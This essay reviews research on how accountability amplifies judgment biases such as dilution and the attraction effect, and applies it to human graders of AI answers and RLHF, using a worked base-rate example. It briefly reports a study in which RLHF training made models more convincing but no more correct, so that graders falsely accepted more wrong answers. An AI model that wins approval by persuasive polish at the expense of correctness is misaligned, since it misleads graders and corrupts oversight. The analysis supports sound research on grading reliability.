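# Biases that accountability pressure amplifies, and what they imply for grading AI answers

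## Accountability and the task of grading AI answers

In the psychology of judgment, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgment to another person or body, called the audience. A doctor who may have to explain a diagnosis to a review board is accountable in this sense. Psychologists can create accountability in a laboratory by telling some participants that an interviewer will later ask for their reasons. They tell the other participants that their responses are anonymous, then compare what the two groups decide.

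People who expect to explain themselves sometimes think harder and make fewer mistakes, but accountability can also make their judgment worse. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter on how intelligence agencies might supervise their analysts, lists experiments in which accountable people gave more realistic probabilities, flattered themselves less and paid more attention to evidence against their own hypothesis. It also lists experiments in which they kept investing because of sunk costs, let weak cues distract them, or accepted plausible but flawed reasoning. Philip Tetlock, who ran many of these experiments, told the journalist Julie Beck, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice" (*The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, 2017).

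*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska et al., 2019) gives a more favorable view. It reviews 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016, selected from more than 7,000 search results, and reports numerous desirable effects on decisions and behavior. Its scoring method may explain some of the disagreement. The review counts each test of an effect as positive, negative or null and averages the counts, so two positive results and one null average 0.67. This average reflects how often accountability helped in the situations experimenters happened to choose, but not how large the effects were, and a favorable average can hide a bias that reliably grows under accountability.

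Five such cases have a substantial experimental record:

- The dilution effect. Nondiagnostic information (information that does not bear on the question) makes people's judgments less extreme than the diagnostic information alone would.
- The attraction and compromise effects. People choose an option more often when someone adds a clearly inferior option similar to it, or when it is the middle one of the set.
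- Ambiguity aversion, which is a preference for known odds over unknown odds.
- Conformity to an audience whose views the judge knows.
- Defensive bolstering, in which people use their thinking to justify a position they have already taken.

None of the 266 experiments involves a person grading a chatbot's answer, because the period the review covers ends too early. People now do this work on a large scale, and they are often accountable to someone.

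### What graders decide, and where their verdicts go

A grader is a person who decides whether an AI answer is correct, or which of several answers is better. Developers use these judgments to test models, scoring each model by the share of its answers that graders accept. Public leaderboards rank models by asking people which of two answers they prefer.

Developers also use the verdicts for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, graders compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate model (the reward model) to predict which answer a grader would prefer. They then adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. Only the graders check the answers against the truth. If they reliably prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, the training rewards the model for producing more of it.

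The serious mistake is therefore false acceptance, in which a grader judges a wrong answer to be correct. Polished but wrong answers are the most likely to cause it, because their fluency, layout, detail or confidence makes them look right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on human feedback can raise the rate at which people accept wrong answers as correct. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge a model's output, produced either before or after the training. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. False acceptances rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems. These figures are two years old and come from small models, so they don't indicate the error rate with a current system. The same mechanism could still operate, however, because it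 requires only graders who are short of time and a training procedure that follows their verdicts.

Newer evidence comes from a related problem, how users rate whole models. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, published in July, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six models from the GPT and Claude families to recreate an image, write an outreach message for a job application and invent funny acronyms. Each person first read a landing page that described the model accurately, presented it as a stronger one, or presented it as a weaker one. Before using the model, people who were told it was a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for people who were told it was a weaker one. After the three tasks, the gap was smaller but had not closed.

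The ratings changed during use depending on how well the model met the person's expectations. On the study's two rating scales, an increase of one standard deviation in expectations met was associated with an increase of about half a standard deviation in the rating. The quality of the finished work had no detectable relation to the change in ratings (the coefficients were −0.01 and 0.11).

That null result is a bit weaker than it looks. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at only about 0.3, so noise could hide a modest link. However, the human raters agreed with each other no better, and GPT-5's scores did separate strong models from weak ones. The study also measured impressions of a model after a session of mostly open-ended work, and nobody had to decide whether a particular answer was right. It bears most directly on leaderboards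 and satisfaction surveys, where Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring what people expected of it. It also suggests that a grader's verdict on a single answer can depend on things outside the answer.

### A question with a tempting wrong answer

Suppose a disease affects 1% of people. A test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

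A grader is comparing two AI answers. Answer A is well laid out. It lists the given figures, explains what a detection rate is, proceeds in steps and confidently concludes that the chance is 90%. Answer B is a couple of plain sentences ending in "about 9%."

Answer B is right, which is easiest to see by counting people instead of multiplying percentages. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 990 are healthy. The test catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 89 of the 990 (9%).

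| Out of 1,000 people | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ill | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy | about 89 | about 901 | 990 |
| Total | about 98 | about 902 | 1,000 |

So about 98 people test positive and 9 of them are ill, and 9 out of 98 is roughly 9%. The same calculation in the form of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is

P(ill | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092.

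Answer A misuses a real number from the problem. Ninety percent is the chance that someone who is ill tests positive, but the question was about the chance that someone who tests positive is ill. These chances differ greatly because healthy people outnumber ill people 99 to 1. Every step of Answer A before the last can be accurate, including its definition of a detection rate. A grader who checks the sentences one at a time may therefore find no error before the conclusion, and may miss it even there.

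If most graders prefer Answer A, the reward model learns from this pair to score A's layout and confidence above B's arithmetic. Accountability could make that outcome more or less likely, depending on how graders have to answer for their verdicts.

### The ground rules

"Accountability" covers many different arrangements. Tetlock and Mellers define it by asking who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing. If one of these conditions changes, the same grader may treat Answers A and B differently.

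If the reviewer who checks the verdicts has mentioned that good medical answers define their terms and show their steps, a grader can please this reviewer by favoring Answer A, which does both, without thinking much about the disease. Graders who don't know what the reviewer believes can't take that shortcut. The sensible way for them to prepare is to think of objections the reviewer might raise before they settle on a view, a habit psychologists call preemptive self-criticism. One objection might be "what about the healthy people who test positive?"

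Tetlock and Mellers also distinguish what people say they think from how they actually think, and accountability can change either. A grader may privately suspect that B is right and still mark A to suit the reviewer. This difference is important in psychology but doesn't affect the reward model, because only the recorded verdict goes into the training data.

The effect of accountability also depends on when people learn that they must justify a judgment. In predecisional accountability they learn this before forming the judgment, and in postdecisional accountability they learn it only afterwards. A grader who knows about the review before reading the two answers hasn't yet committed to either, whereas one who is asked for reasons after choosing A has a motive to defend that choice.

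Graders can be held accountable for process, meaning how they reached a judgment, or for outcome, meaning how it turned out. A reviewer who asks "how did you check the 90%?" imposes process accountability, while one who compares verdicts with an answer key imposes outcome accountability. Laboratory evidence favors process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite studies in which people accountable for process searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less inclined to keep putting resources into a failing project. One proposed explanation is that the stress of answering for results they cannot fully control makes people rigid, whereas people who answer for their procedure feel safe as long as it is defensible. Another is that a demand for accuracy offers no guidance on how to be accurate.

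But Patil and colleagues doubt that this advantage would carry over to a workplace. In most of the experiments, participants under process accountability did not know which procedures their evaluators thought good, while participants under outcome accountability often did know the standard. Some of the apparent advantage of process accountability may therefore come from not knowing what the audience wants. Organizations usually write their procedures down, so people can satisfy the audience by following accepted practice, even when that practice is bad. For example, if a grading rubric awards points for defined terms and visible steps, a grader can use it to defend a preference for Answer A line by line.

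Outcome accountability requires someone to know the right answers. A company that already knew them all would have little need for graders, so in practice it can check only a sample of their work. People also learn to manipulate the measure they are judged by. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses depended on beating the previous year's earnings. The managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services they had not yet received. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that analysts' managers could similarly inflate accuracy scores by taking on more easy predictions. A grader who can choose which items to grade could also inflate their score by choosing easy ones.

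The consequences an audience attaches to each kind of error can change people's verdicts without making them more perceptive. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three forecasters who are equally good at telling which countries are building nuclear weapons. They differ only in how much evidence they require before raising an alarm. The one who requires the least evidence misses few weapons programs but raises many false alarms.

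Graders have a similar threshold for accepting answers. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, half of them wrong, a grader accepts 20 of the wrong ones and rejects 5 of the right ones. After a warning that the reviewer punishes false acceptances, the grader accepts 10 wrong answers and rejects 15 right ones. False acceptances have halved, but the total number of errors is still 25. Anyone who reports that accountability made graders more careful needs to give both error rates.

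Legitimacy is the least studied of the ground rules. It means that the audience has a good reason to ask and asks with respect. Patil and colleagues point out that a word or two can turn a request into a demand. For example, "justify your views" has an accusing tone that "help us to understand why you see things as you do" lacks. They expect people to react badly to oversight that treats them as lazy or incompetent, but concede that researchers don't yet know what these small signals do. The older experiments also mixed the type of accountability with personal attention. Participants under process accountability usually expected an interview about their thinking, while those under outcome accountability sometimes got only a cash bonus. Part of the benefit of process accountability may therefore come from someone taking an interest.

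### When accountability reduces a bias, leaves it alone or amplifies it

Ground rules explain why one form of accountability works better than another, but not why a single form, imposed on the same sort of people, reduces some biases and increases others. Lerner and Tetlock treated this as a central question in their review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), and returned to it in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (2003). They argue that the effect depends on where the bias comes from.

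Accountability reduces a bias that comes from too little self-critical effort. For example, a hurried grader accepts Answer A because it ends in "90%" and the problem also contains "90%." This grader is able to count the false positives but hasn't bothered. Expecting to explain the verdict to a reviewer could be enough to make the grader count them and correct the error.

Accountability has no effect when correcting the bias takes training that the judge lacks. A motivated grader who has never learned how to combine a base rate (here, the 1% who have the disease) with a test result can reread both answers for half an hour and still reach the same judgment. Teaching this grader to count people out of 1,000 would help more than any amount of review.

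Accountability amplifies a bias in two situations. One is when the judge already uses irrelevant cues and extra effort means using more of them. According to Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017), people who must account for their procedure often consider more of the relevant cues but are also more likely to consider irrelevant ones, a known drawback of process accountability. A conscientious grader looking for things to mention to the reviewer will find plenty in Answer A, such as the headings, definitions and tidy steps, none of which bears on whether the answer is 90% or 9%.

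In the other situation, the biased choice is also the easiest to justify. A reviewer who has not done the arithmetic would easily accept "I chose A because it explains its reasoning and uses the test's own detection rate." But "I chose B because a positive result on a test that catches 90% of cases means you are probably healthy" would sound like a mistake, and the grader would have to explain the arithmetic to defend it. Graders who are sure of the arithmetic can do that, but those who only half trust it have a reason to pick A, and the reason gets stronger the more they worry about facing the reviewer.

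These three possibilities can all occur in one grading team at the same time, since they depend on what each grader knows and finds easy to defend. This makes the account useful for diagnosis but also easy to abuse. When accountable people do worse in an experiment, researchers can always claim afterwards that the biased option was easier to justify. That explanation is circular unless they establish which option people find easier to defend, or which information is irrelevant, separately from the choices they are trying to explain.

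## The dilution effect in predictions about a student and a patient

Experiments on the dilution effect can avoid this circularity. Researchers ask one group of people which facts are irrelevant to a question, then test whether those facts influence a second group's answers.

In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley asked people to predict a student's grade point average (GPA), the average of all course grades, usually out of 4.0. People who learned only how long the student studied predicted low grades for 3 hours a week and high grades for 31. Others also learned facts that a pretest group had rated completely irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept. These facts moved the predictions toward the average, sometimes dramatically.

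Nisbett and colleagues explained this with the representativeness heuristic, a shortcut in which people judge how likely an outcome is by how much the case resembles a typical example of it. Shared features increase the resemblance and unshared features reduce it. Someone who studies 3 hours a week looks a lot like a typical failing student. Learning that this person also plays tennis and keeps plants slightly weakens the resemblance, because most people don't associate those details with failing.

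### What accountability did to the predictions

Tetlock's earlier experiments found that accountability made people less overconfident and less attached to first impressions, apparently because they considered more of the evidence. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, reasoned that considering more of the evidence would hurt judgment when only one or two facts matter and the rest are irrelevant.

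In the study, 160 undergraduates read about Robert, a student, and David, a psychotherapy patient. The participants predicted Robert's GPA and rated, on a scale from 1 to 11, how likely David was to be a child abuser. Each prediction had 16 conditions with ten people in each.

Everyone received some relevant information. Robert studied either 31 hours a week or 3. David either had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, or wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. A control group learned nothing more. The other participants received one of these additions:

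- Irrelevant facts. Robert was cheerful, his friends thought him honest, he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. David had an IQ of 110, liked telling jokes and had hurt his back skiing.
- Supporting facts. The Robert who studied 31 hours also found his courses extremely interesting, and the Robert who studied 3 hours found them boring.
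- Conflicting facts. The Robert who studied 31 hours found his courses boring, and the Robert who studied 3 hours found them extremely interesting.

Half of the participants learned, before they read anything, that researchers would later interview them about the kinds of information people use to form impressions. They signed a form allowing the interviewer to tape the interview. The other half learned that their answers were confidential and that even the experimenter would not know them. Accountability was therefore predecisional, and the accountable participants did not know what the interviewer would like to hear.

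Tetlock and Boettger checked that students like these considered the irrelevant facts irrelevant. At least 80% of a pretest group had to rate a fact as having no predictive value. A second group confirmed that the facts were still uninformative when taken together. A third confirmed that they did not suggest an average result. This last check is probably the most important, because if people believe that cheerful students get average grades, then moving a prediction toward the average on hearing that Robert is cheerful is a reasonable inference and not a bias.

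Participants who found the information useless could give neutral answers by predicting a GPA of 3.0 for Robert, roughly the average at Berkeley, and marking 6 for David, the middle of the scale. The table gives the average distance of the predictions from these answers, so a larger number means a more extreme prediction.

| Information | Robert, anonymous | Robert, accountable | David, anonymous | David, accountable |
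| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant facts only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Irrelevant facts added | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Conflicting facts added | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Supporting facts added | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Anonymous participants showed the ordinary dilution effect. Irrelevant facts reduced the distance between their predictions and the average by 45% for Robert and 38% for David. Among accountable participants, the reduction was about 82% in both cases. When accountable participants knew only Robert's study hours, their mean prediction was about 0.6 grade points from the average. When they also read about the tennis and the cheerfulness, it was about 0.1 grade points away.

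With only relevant facts, accountable people made slightly more extreme predictions than anonymous people. With supporting facts added, their predictions were more extreme still, and for David the difference was a full point on the scale (3.65 against 2.65). Accountable people were therefore willing to make extreme predictions when they had several reasons to, which counts against the explanation that they simply play safe. Extreme predictions are embarrassing when they fail, so someone facing an interview may drift toward the middle of any scale, much as people who must justify a choice often take the middle option. But that would have made accountable predictions milder in every row of the table.

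They were probably willing to make more extreme predictions for the same reason that they showed dilution. Someone preparing for an interview considers what each fact implies. If the extra facts are that Robert loves his courses and enjoys intellectual activities, each is another reason to expect high grades, so considering them all leaves a person more convinced than skimming them would. But a person who puts the same effort into facts about tennis and dating finds implications that aren't there.

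For Robert, accountability brought the values in the second and third rows closer together. Accountable participants were almost as moderate after reading about his hobbies (0.11) as after reading evidence that contradicted his study habits (0.075). Tetlock and Boettger had considered the possibility that accountability would make people more discriminating, so that they ignored irrelevant facts and gave full weight to conflicting ones. That should have moved the values further apart.

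### What the accountable participants were thinking

Before predicting, each participant spent five minutes writing down thoughts about the evidence. Two coders scored these notes from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which measures how many viewpoints a person distinguishes and how far they connect them. A note that Robert does nothing but study has one theme and would score near 1. A note that he works hard, but only when a subject interests him, distinguishes two sides and would score about 3. Scores of 5 and above require a connection between ideas, for example that talent and enjoyment together make someone a star performer. The coders agreed closely (a correlation of 0.89), though one of them knew the hypotheses.

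Among participants who read irrelevant facts about Robert, the average complexity score was 2.10 with accountability and 1.50 without. For David, the scores were 2.10 and 1.60. When participants knew only Robert's study hours, accountability made almost no difference (1.35 and 1.40), presumably because they had little information to work with. All these scores are near the bottom of the scale, and a 2 requires little more than a qualifier or an admission of uncertainty, so accountability made participants' impressions only slightly more complex.

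The notes reveal more than the scores. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability and expected it to harm his grades. Another decided that cheerful people are superficial. A third reasoned that someone who plays sports has plenty of energy and should do well. The description contains nothing to check these inferences against, and some point to higher grades while others point to lower ones.

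Complex thinking explains part of the effect but probably not all of it. Among participants who read irrelevant facts about Robert, accountability correlated at −0.36 with the extremity of the prediction. When Tetlock and Boettger controlled for complexity, the correlation shrank to −0.21. For David, it shrank from −0.35 to −0.23. After a similar adjustment, the extra dilution under accountability remained statistically significant for Robert and fell just short of significance for David. Tetlock and Boettger did not assign participants to think in complex or simple ways, so some other difference between participants could also explain these correlations.

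With irrelevant facts, participants who wrote more complex notes made milder predictions (the correlation between complexity and extremity was −0.46 for both Robert and David). With supporting facts, they made slightly more extreme ones (0.25 and 0.23). This reversal makes the explanation more plausible, because it would not appear if complex thinkers were simply more cautious in general.

### Bayes' rule and averaging

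Suppose a grader finds an error in an AI answer and concludes that the answer has only a 10% chance of being correct. The grader then notices five features unrelated to correctness, such as headings and a friendly opening. The numbers that follow are made up for illustration.

Under Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio: the chance of seeing that evidence if the answer is right, divided by the chance of seeing it if the answer is wrong. An irrelevant feature is equally common in right and wrong answers, so its ratio is 1. The odds begin at 1 to 9 and stay there:

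(1/9) × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1/9, which is a 10% chance.

Now suppose the grader averages instead. The error suggests 10% and has a weight of 1. Each irrelevant feature suggests nothing either way, which the grader treats as 50%, and has a smaller weight w:

estimate = (1 × 10% + 5 × w × 50%) / (1 + 5w).

If w is 0.2, the estimate is 60% divided by 2, or 30%. If accountability leads the grader to take each feature more seriously and w rises to 0.4, the estimate is 110% divided by 3, or about 37%. The grader's mistake is to treat an uninformative feature as evidence that the chance is 50%.

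Simple averaging doesn't reproduce all of the 1989 results. Two errors that each suggest 10% would average to 10%, but accountable participants made more extreme predictions when they received additional supporting facts. One fix is to assume that people start with a neutral impression and that each relevant fact partly displaces it. The example is most useful for showing how a harmless-looking feature can move a judgment at all.

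### Were the participants wrong to use the extra facts?

People rarely mention irrelevant things in conversation, and the philosopher Paul Grice treated this as one of its basic conventions. When a researcher tells a participant that Robert is cheerful, the participant can reasonably conclude that the researcher had a reason for mentioning it. Tetlock and Boettger raised this objection to their own experiment, and conceded that both the dilution and its growth under accountability might partly reflect participants' belief that the researcher wanted them to use all the information.

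Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger tested the objection in 1996 by varying whether participants could assume that the information was relevant. Accountability increased dilution when they could, but accountable participants stopped diluting their predictions when the researchers explicitly withdrew the assumption. This suggests that accountable people can set irrelevant facts aside once they have permission to.

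Researchers have disagreed more broadly about whether the dilution effect depends on conversational conventions. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, gave people favorable or unfavorable information about a product and found that irrelevant additions stopped diluting their judgments when something called the additions' relevance into question. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalyzed their data and found at best weak support for the conversational explanation. His own experiment with 224 people found no support, and a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of the available studies' results) also indicated that dilution occurs whether or not conversational conventions apply. Igou (2007), in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*, defended the original result.

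In three experiments with 259 people, Kemmelmeier (2004, *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*) found that telling participants to distinguish relevant from irrelevant information did not reduce dilution. The effect disappeared only when participants removed the irrelevant items before making their judgment. This is hard to explain if people use irrelevant facts only out of politeness toward the researcher, because the instruction should then have made them feel free to ignore those facts.

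The conversational explanation is less reassuring for graders because the convention that people mention only what matters may also apply to AI answers, which read like contributions to a conversation. A grading guide that includes points for layout even makes the relevance of layout explicit.

### Later tests

The ordinary dilution effect failed to replicate in a preregistered study of the task that made it known. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, repeated the GPA prediction task with 796 participants. They varied the particular facts so that the result would not depend on one odd item, and they found no sign of dilution.

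By contrast, *The Moral Dilution Effect* reports four studies with 2,535 participants in which irrelevant details made people's moral judgments of both good and bad actors less extreme. Dilution evidently occurs in some tasks, but irrelevant facts may not always cause it. Neither set of results establishes how accountability affects dilution. A task that produces no dilution when people answer anonymously could still produce some when they are accountable and strain to find a use for every fact.

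Auditors are the closest thing to professional graders in this literature, because they sift through a lot of material, most of it irrelevant to any particular question, and a superior reviews their conclusions. Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, describe a 1992 study by Hackenbrack in which irrelevant evidence made auditors' estimates of fraud risk less extreme. Two 1997 experiments, one by Hoffman and Patton and the other by Glover, tested accountability directly and found that auditors diluted their judgments to a similar degree whether or not they were accountable. Glover also found that time pressure reduced the effect, which fits the idea that extra thought about irrelevant facts contributes to it.

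These null results count against the claim that accountability always magnifies dilution. One possible explanation is that auditors, who work under review every day, keep preparing for questions even when an experimenter tells them that nobody will check their answers. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (Favere-Marchesi and Pincus, 2006) did find that accountability affected both how often internal auditors diluted their judgments and by how much. The level of the person they reported to made no significant difference.

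Experience may matter more than accountability here. Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* reports that a 1999 study by Shelton found dilution among senior auditors, who are fairly junior despite the title, but not among experienced managers and partners. *Do the Right Thing* reports a similar result in advertising. Accountable professionals who received market research with little bearing on the problem relied more heavily on their own judgment, unlike the students who read meaning into Robert's tennis. Accountability also made the professionals more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate, whereas Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students were less confident than the anonymous ones.

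The 1989 experiment shows that accountability can magnify dilution in people without expertise who believe that the facts they are given were included for a reason. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect is, because each average in the table comes from only 20 people, even with the two directions of evidence combined, and the extra dilution under accountability was only narrowly significant at the conventional 5% level.

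### Does accountability for process prevent dilution?

Patil and colleagues credit process accountability with better calibration, citing an experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996). Good calibration means that, for example, about 70% of the events someone gives a 70% chance happen. In the experiment, people under outcome accountability expected an evaluator to compare their answers with a statistical model's predictions.

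Better calibration is a real advantage, but it can occur alongside severe dilution. If half the answers in a batch are correct, a grader who gives every one of them a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answers are correct. People are often overconfident, so anything that pulls their estimates toward the middle, including irrelevant facts, can improve their calibration. Tetlock and Boettger noticed in their own research that the more complex thinking that had reduced overconfidence in an earlier personality-prediction task helped produce underconfidence in predictions about Robert and David. To show whether process accountability helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, an experiment on calibration must therefore also measure how far apart their estimates for the two are.

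The interview in the 1989 experiment was close to process accountability, because participants expected questions about the information they used. This may partly explain the dilution effect. "I considered his study habits, his temperament and his social life" sounds more thorough than "I looked at the study hours and ignored everything else," even though the second procedure is better here.

People held accountable for outcomes may not use a simple, good procedure either. Patil and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen that gave participants an explicit rule for combining the evidence. Those held accountable for their accuracy were less likely to use the rule and looked for something better.

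### Answer A and its polish

In the disease-test example, a grader who notices that Answer A's 90% is the answer to the wrong question has strong evidence against Answer A, though its layout and confidence may dilute that evidence. A grader who misses the error has no such evidence and is left to judge by layout and confidence alone.

Suppose two graders have spotted the error and, on that evidence, give Answer A a 10% chance of being correct. After doing the arithmetic, both give Answer B a 90% chance. The first grader thinks headings and definitions have no bearing on correctness but still includes them in the estimate, each at 50%. The second takes polish as a sign of quality, and so assigns 80% to each of Answer A's five polished features and 20% to each of Answer B's five plain features. The table applies the same illustrative averaging formula to both graders.

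| How the grader treats polish | Weight of each feature | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As irrelevant | 0.2 | 30% | 70% |
| As irrelevant | 0.4 | 37% | 63% |
| As a sign of quality | 0.2 | 45% | 55% |
| As a sign of quality | 0.4 | 57% | 43% |

The grader who treats polish as irrelevant never prefers Answer A. Dilution pulls both estimates toward 50% but not past it, so on its own it weakens the preference for the right answer without reversing it. It can still cause false acceptances when the threshold for rejecting an answer is strict. If the instructions are to reject an answer only when its chance of being correct is below 20%, this grader would reject Answer A based on the error alone but accept it after averaging in the headings.

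Taking polish as a sign of quality is more dangerous. The grader still prefers Answer B at the lower weight, but the preference flips at the higher weight. This error is overweighting, or giving a cue more influence than it deserves, rather than dilution in the strict sense. But accountability could increase it in the same way.

Polish may be weak evidence of correctness. If each of the five polished features were 1.2 times as common in right answers as in wrong ones, and the features were independent, Bayes' rule would raise the chance that Answer A is right from 10% to about 22%. But they are hardly independent, because a single habit of style can produce all five. Counted as one piece of evidence, they raise the chance to about 12%. A conscientious grader who lists the headings, definitions and numbered steps as separate points in Answer A's favor is counting the same evidence several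 times.

Research on different kinds of irrelevant information suggests that polish can easily mislead. Fein and Hilton (1992), in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members*, found that irrelevant details about a political candidate weakened the link between people's attitude toward the candidate's party and their intention to vote for the candidate. The effect was stronger when the details were of a kind that is usually informative. In a master's thesis on hiring, which is thinner evidence, Seth found that judges ignored plainly irrelevant facts about candidates but were swayed by facts that merely seemed relevant. Definitions and visible steps often help a reader evaluate an answer, so they are much harder to dismiss than the color of the page.

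How typical the details are may also matter. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart argue that irrelevant details dilute a prediction when they make the person a worse fit for the category, and that details typical of the category can remove or reverse the effect. If graders picture wrong answers as short and sloppy, Answer A won't look like one, and its polish will count in its favor. Graders who have seen hundreds of well-formatted wrong answers should picture them differently and have less reason to be impressed.

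A checklist won't necessarily help. Wood gave 140 senior auditors a case to assess for fraud, some with a list of red flags and some without. Auditors who used the list lowered their estimates of fraud more in response to irrelevant information than those without it. Wood suggests that the list encouraged them to compare the company with a typical fraud and to treat everything that didn't match as reassuring. A list of common signs of wrong AI answers could have the same effect on a grader, who might be reassured by the signs an answer lacks and give too little weight to the one it has.

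Changing the format looks more promising. Eilifsen and colleagues found that auditors diluted their judgments less, though still somewhat, when they received the information and gave their answers as frequencies instead of probabilities. The benefit was greatest when the irrelevant information was favorable to the company. A grader looking at a well-presented answer is in roughly the same position, though nobody in these experiments was grading an AI answer. The table for the disease test uses the same kind of format, counting ill and healthy people out of 1,000.

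### When correct sentences outvote an error

Besides being polished, Answer A has the advantage that most of its sentences are true. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, August 2026) examined whether this kind of advantage influences people who label AI-written summaries. A summary is faithful if the source document supports every sentence, so one unsupported sentence should fail it. If a supported sentence scores 1 and an unsupported one scores 0, the summary's score should be its lowest sentence score. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence should therefore score 0, but its mean is 0.67, and someone judging by overall impression might well pass it.

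Most of the datasets contain only one human verdict per summary. Zhang and colleagues therefore had five language models judge each sentence separately, then checked whether the human verdicts correlated better with the minimum or the mean of these judgments. On two of the four datasets, the mean did better for all five models. On the largest, with 20,000 summaries, the human verdicts correlated at 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum when the most accurate model judged the sentences. On the other two datasets, the mean did better for three of the five models.

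When a model wrongly flags a sentence, it distorts the minimum more than the mean, and this alone could have favored the mean. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand how often each model erred on a sample of 492 sentences, and calculated that the error rates were too low to explain the result. They also examined 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had accepted. A human reviewer confirmed that 61 of them were real errors. The sample is small, but it shows that some of the accepted summaries were wrong.

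It is less clear that correct sentences outweighed the errors in the labelers' judgments. The labelers may have missed the errors. If a labeler overlooks each error half the time, a summary with one error passes half the time and a summary with two passes a quarter of the time. Verdicts would then track the share of correct sentences fairly well, even if the labeler never averaged the correct sentences with the incorrect ones.

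Accountability may affect these two kinds of grader differently. Someone who misses errors because they rush should miss fewer when they expect to explain their verdict. Someone who sees the error in Answer A's last line, but weighs it against nine accurate sentences, could become more lenient by taking those nine sentences more seriously. Zhang and colleagues did not vary accountability, so their results can't show which would happen. An experiment could test this by having people mark each sentence as true or false before giving an overall verdict, with only half of them expecting an interview. If accountable graders marked the false sentence as false more often but still passed the answer, the problem would be how they combined their judgments, not how carefully they read.

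## The attraction effect in choices that must be justified

In experiments on the attraction effect, researchers add an irrelevant option to a choice, rather than irrelevant facts about a person as in the dilution experiments. Some people choose between two options, and others choose from the same two plus a decoy, a third option that almost nobody wants. The decoy makes one of the original two more popular.

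Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested this with beers that differed only in price and a quality rating.

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap beer | $1.90 | 65 |
| Better beer | $2.80 | 75 |
| Decoy for the better beer | $3.10 | 75 |
| Decoy for the cheap beer | $2.20 | 65 |

If the beers are plotted on a chart where quality increases toward the top and price falls toward the right, a move up or to the right is always an improvement. The better beer is at the upper left and the cheap beer at the lower right. The $3.10 beer is directly to the left of the better beer, with the same quality and a higher price. The better beer dominates it, meaning it is at least as good on both attributes and better on one. The cheap beer doesn't dominate the $3.10 beer, because its quality is lower. Researchers call this asymmetric dominance, since only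 one of the two original options dominates the decoy. Similarly, the $2.20 beer is directly to the left of the cheap beer, and only the cheap beer dominates it.

Neither decoy should help the beer that dominates it. Most theories of choice include a principle called regularity, which holds that adding an option y to a set S cannot raise the probability that people choose an option x already in the set:

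P(x | S with y added) ≤ P(x | S).

Someone who picks the better beer out of three prefers it to both of the others, so they would also have picked it if the only alternative were the cheap beer. Adding a third beer can therefore reduce the number of people who choose the better beer but can't increase it. This assumes that people's preferences are stable and that people learn nothing about the old options from the new one.

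### A reason that doesn't depend on the audience's tastes

Huber, Payne and Puto reported violations of regularity in 1982. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) discusses one of several explanations, that the decoy widens the range of an attribute. The gap between a $1.90 beer and a $2.80 beer looks smaller when a third beer costs $3.10.

Simonson proposed that the decoy also gives people a reason for their choice. For example, a student who can't decide between the two original beers might expect classmates to ask about the choice. "I care more about quality than price" is a risky defense, because the classmates may care more about price. "It's as good as the $3.10 beer and costs 30 cents less" is true whatever they care about. Simonson therefore predicted a stronger attraction effect among people who must justify their choice to an audience whose preferences they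 don't know.

The second defense is true but irrelevant, because it only justifies choosing the better beer over the decoy. The difficult choice was between the better beer and the cheap one.

### Named in class or confidential

In a pilot study, 147 marketing students chose from sets of this kind. Simonson told some of them that the class would evaluate their individual choices and might ask for a justification, and promised the others complete confidentiality. The attraction effect was significantly stronger in the first group (t = 2.46).

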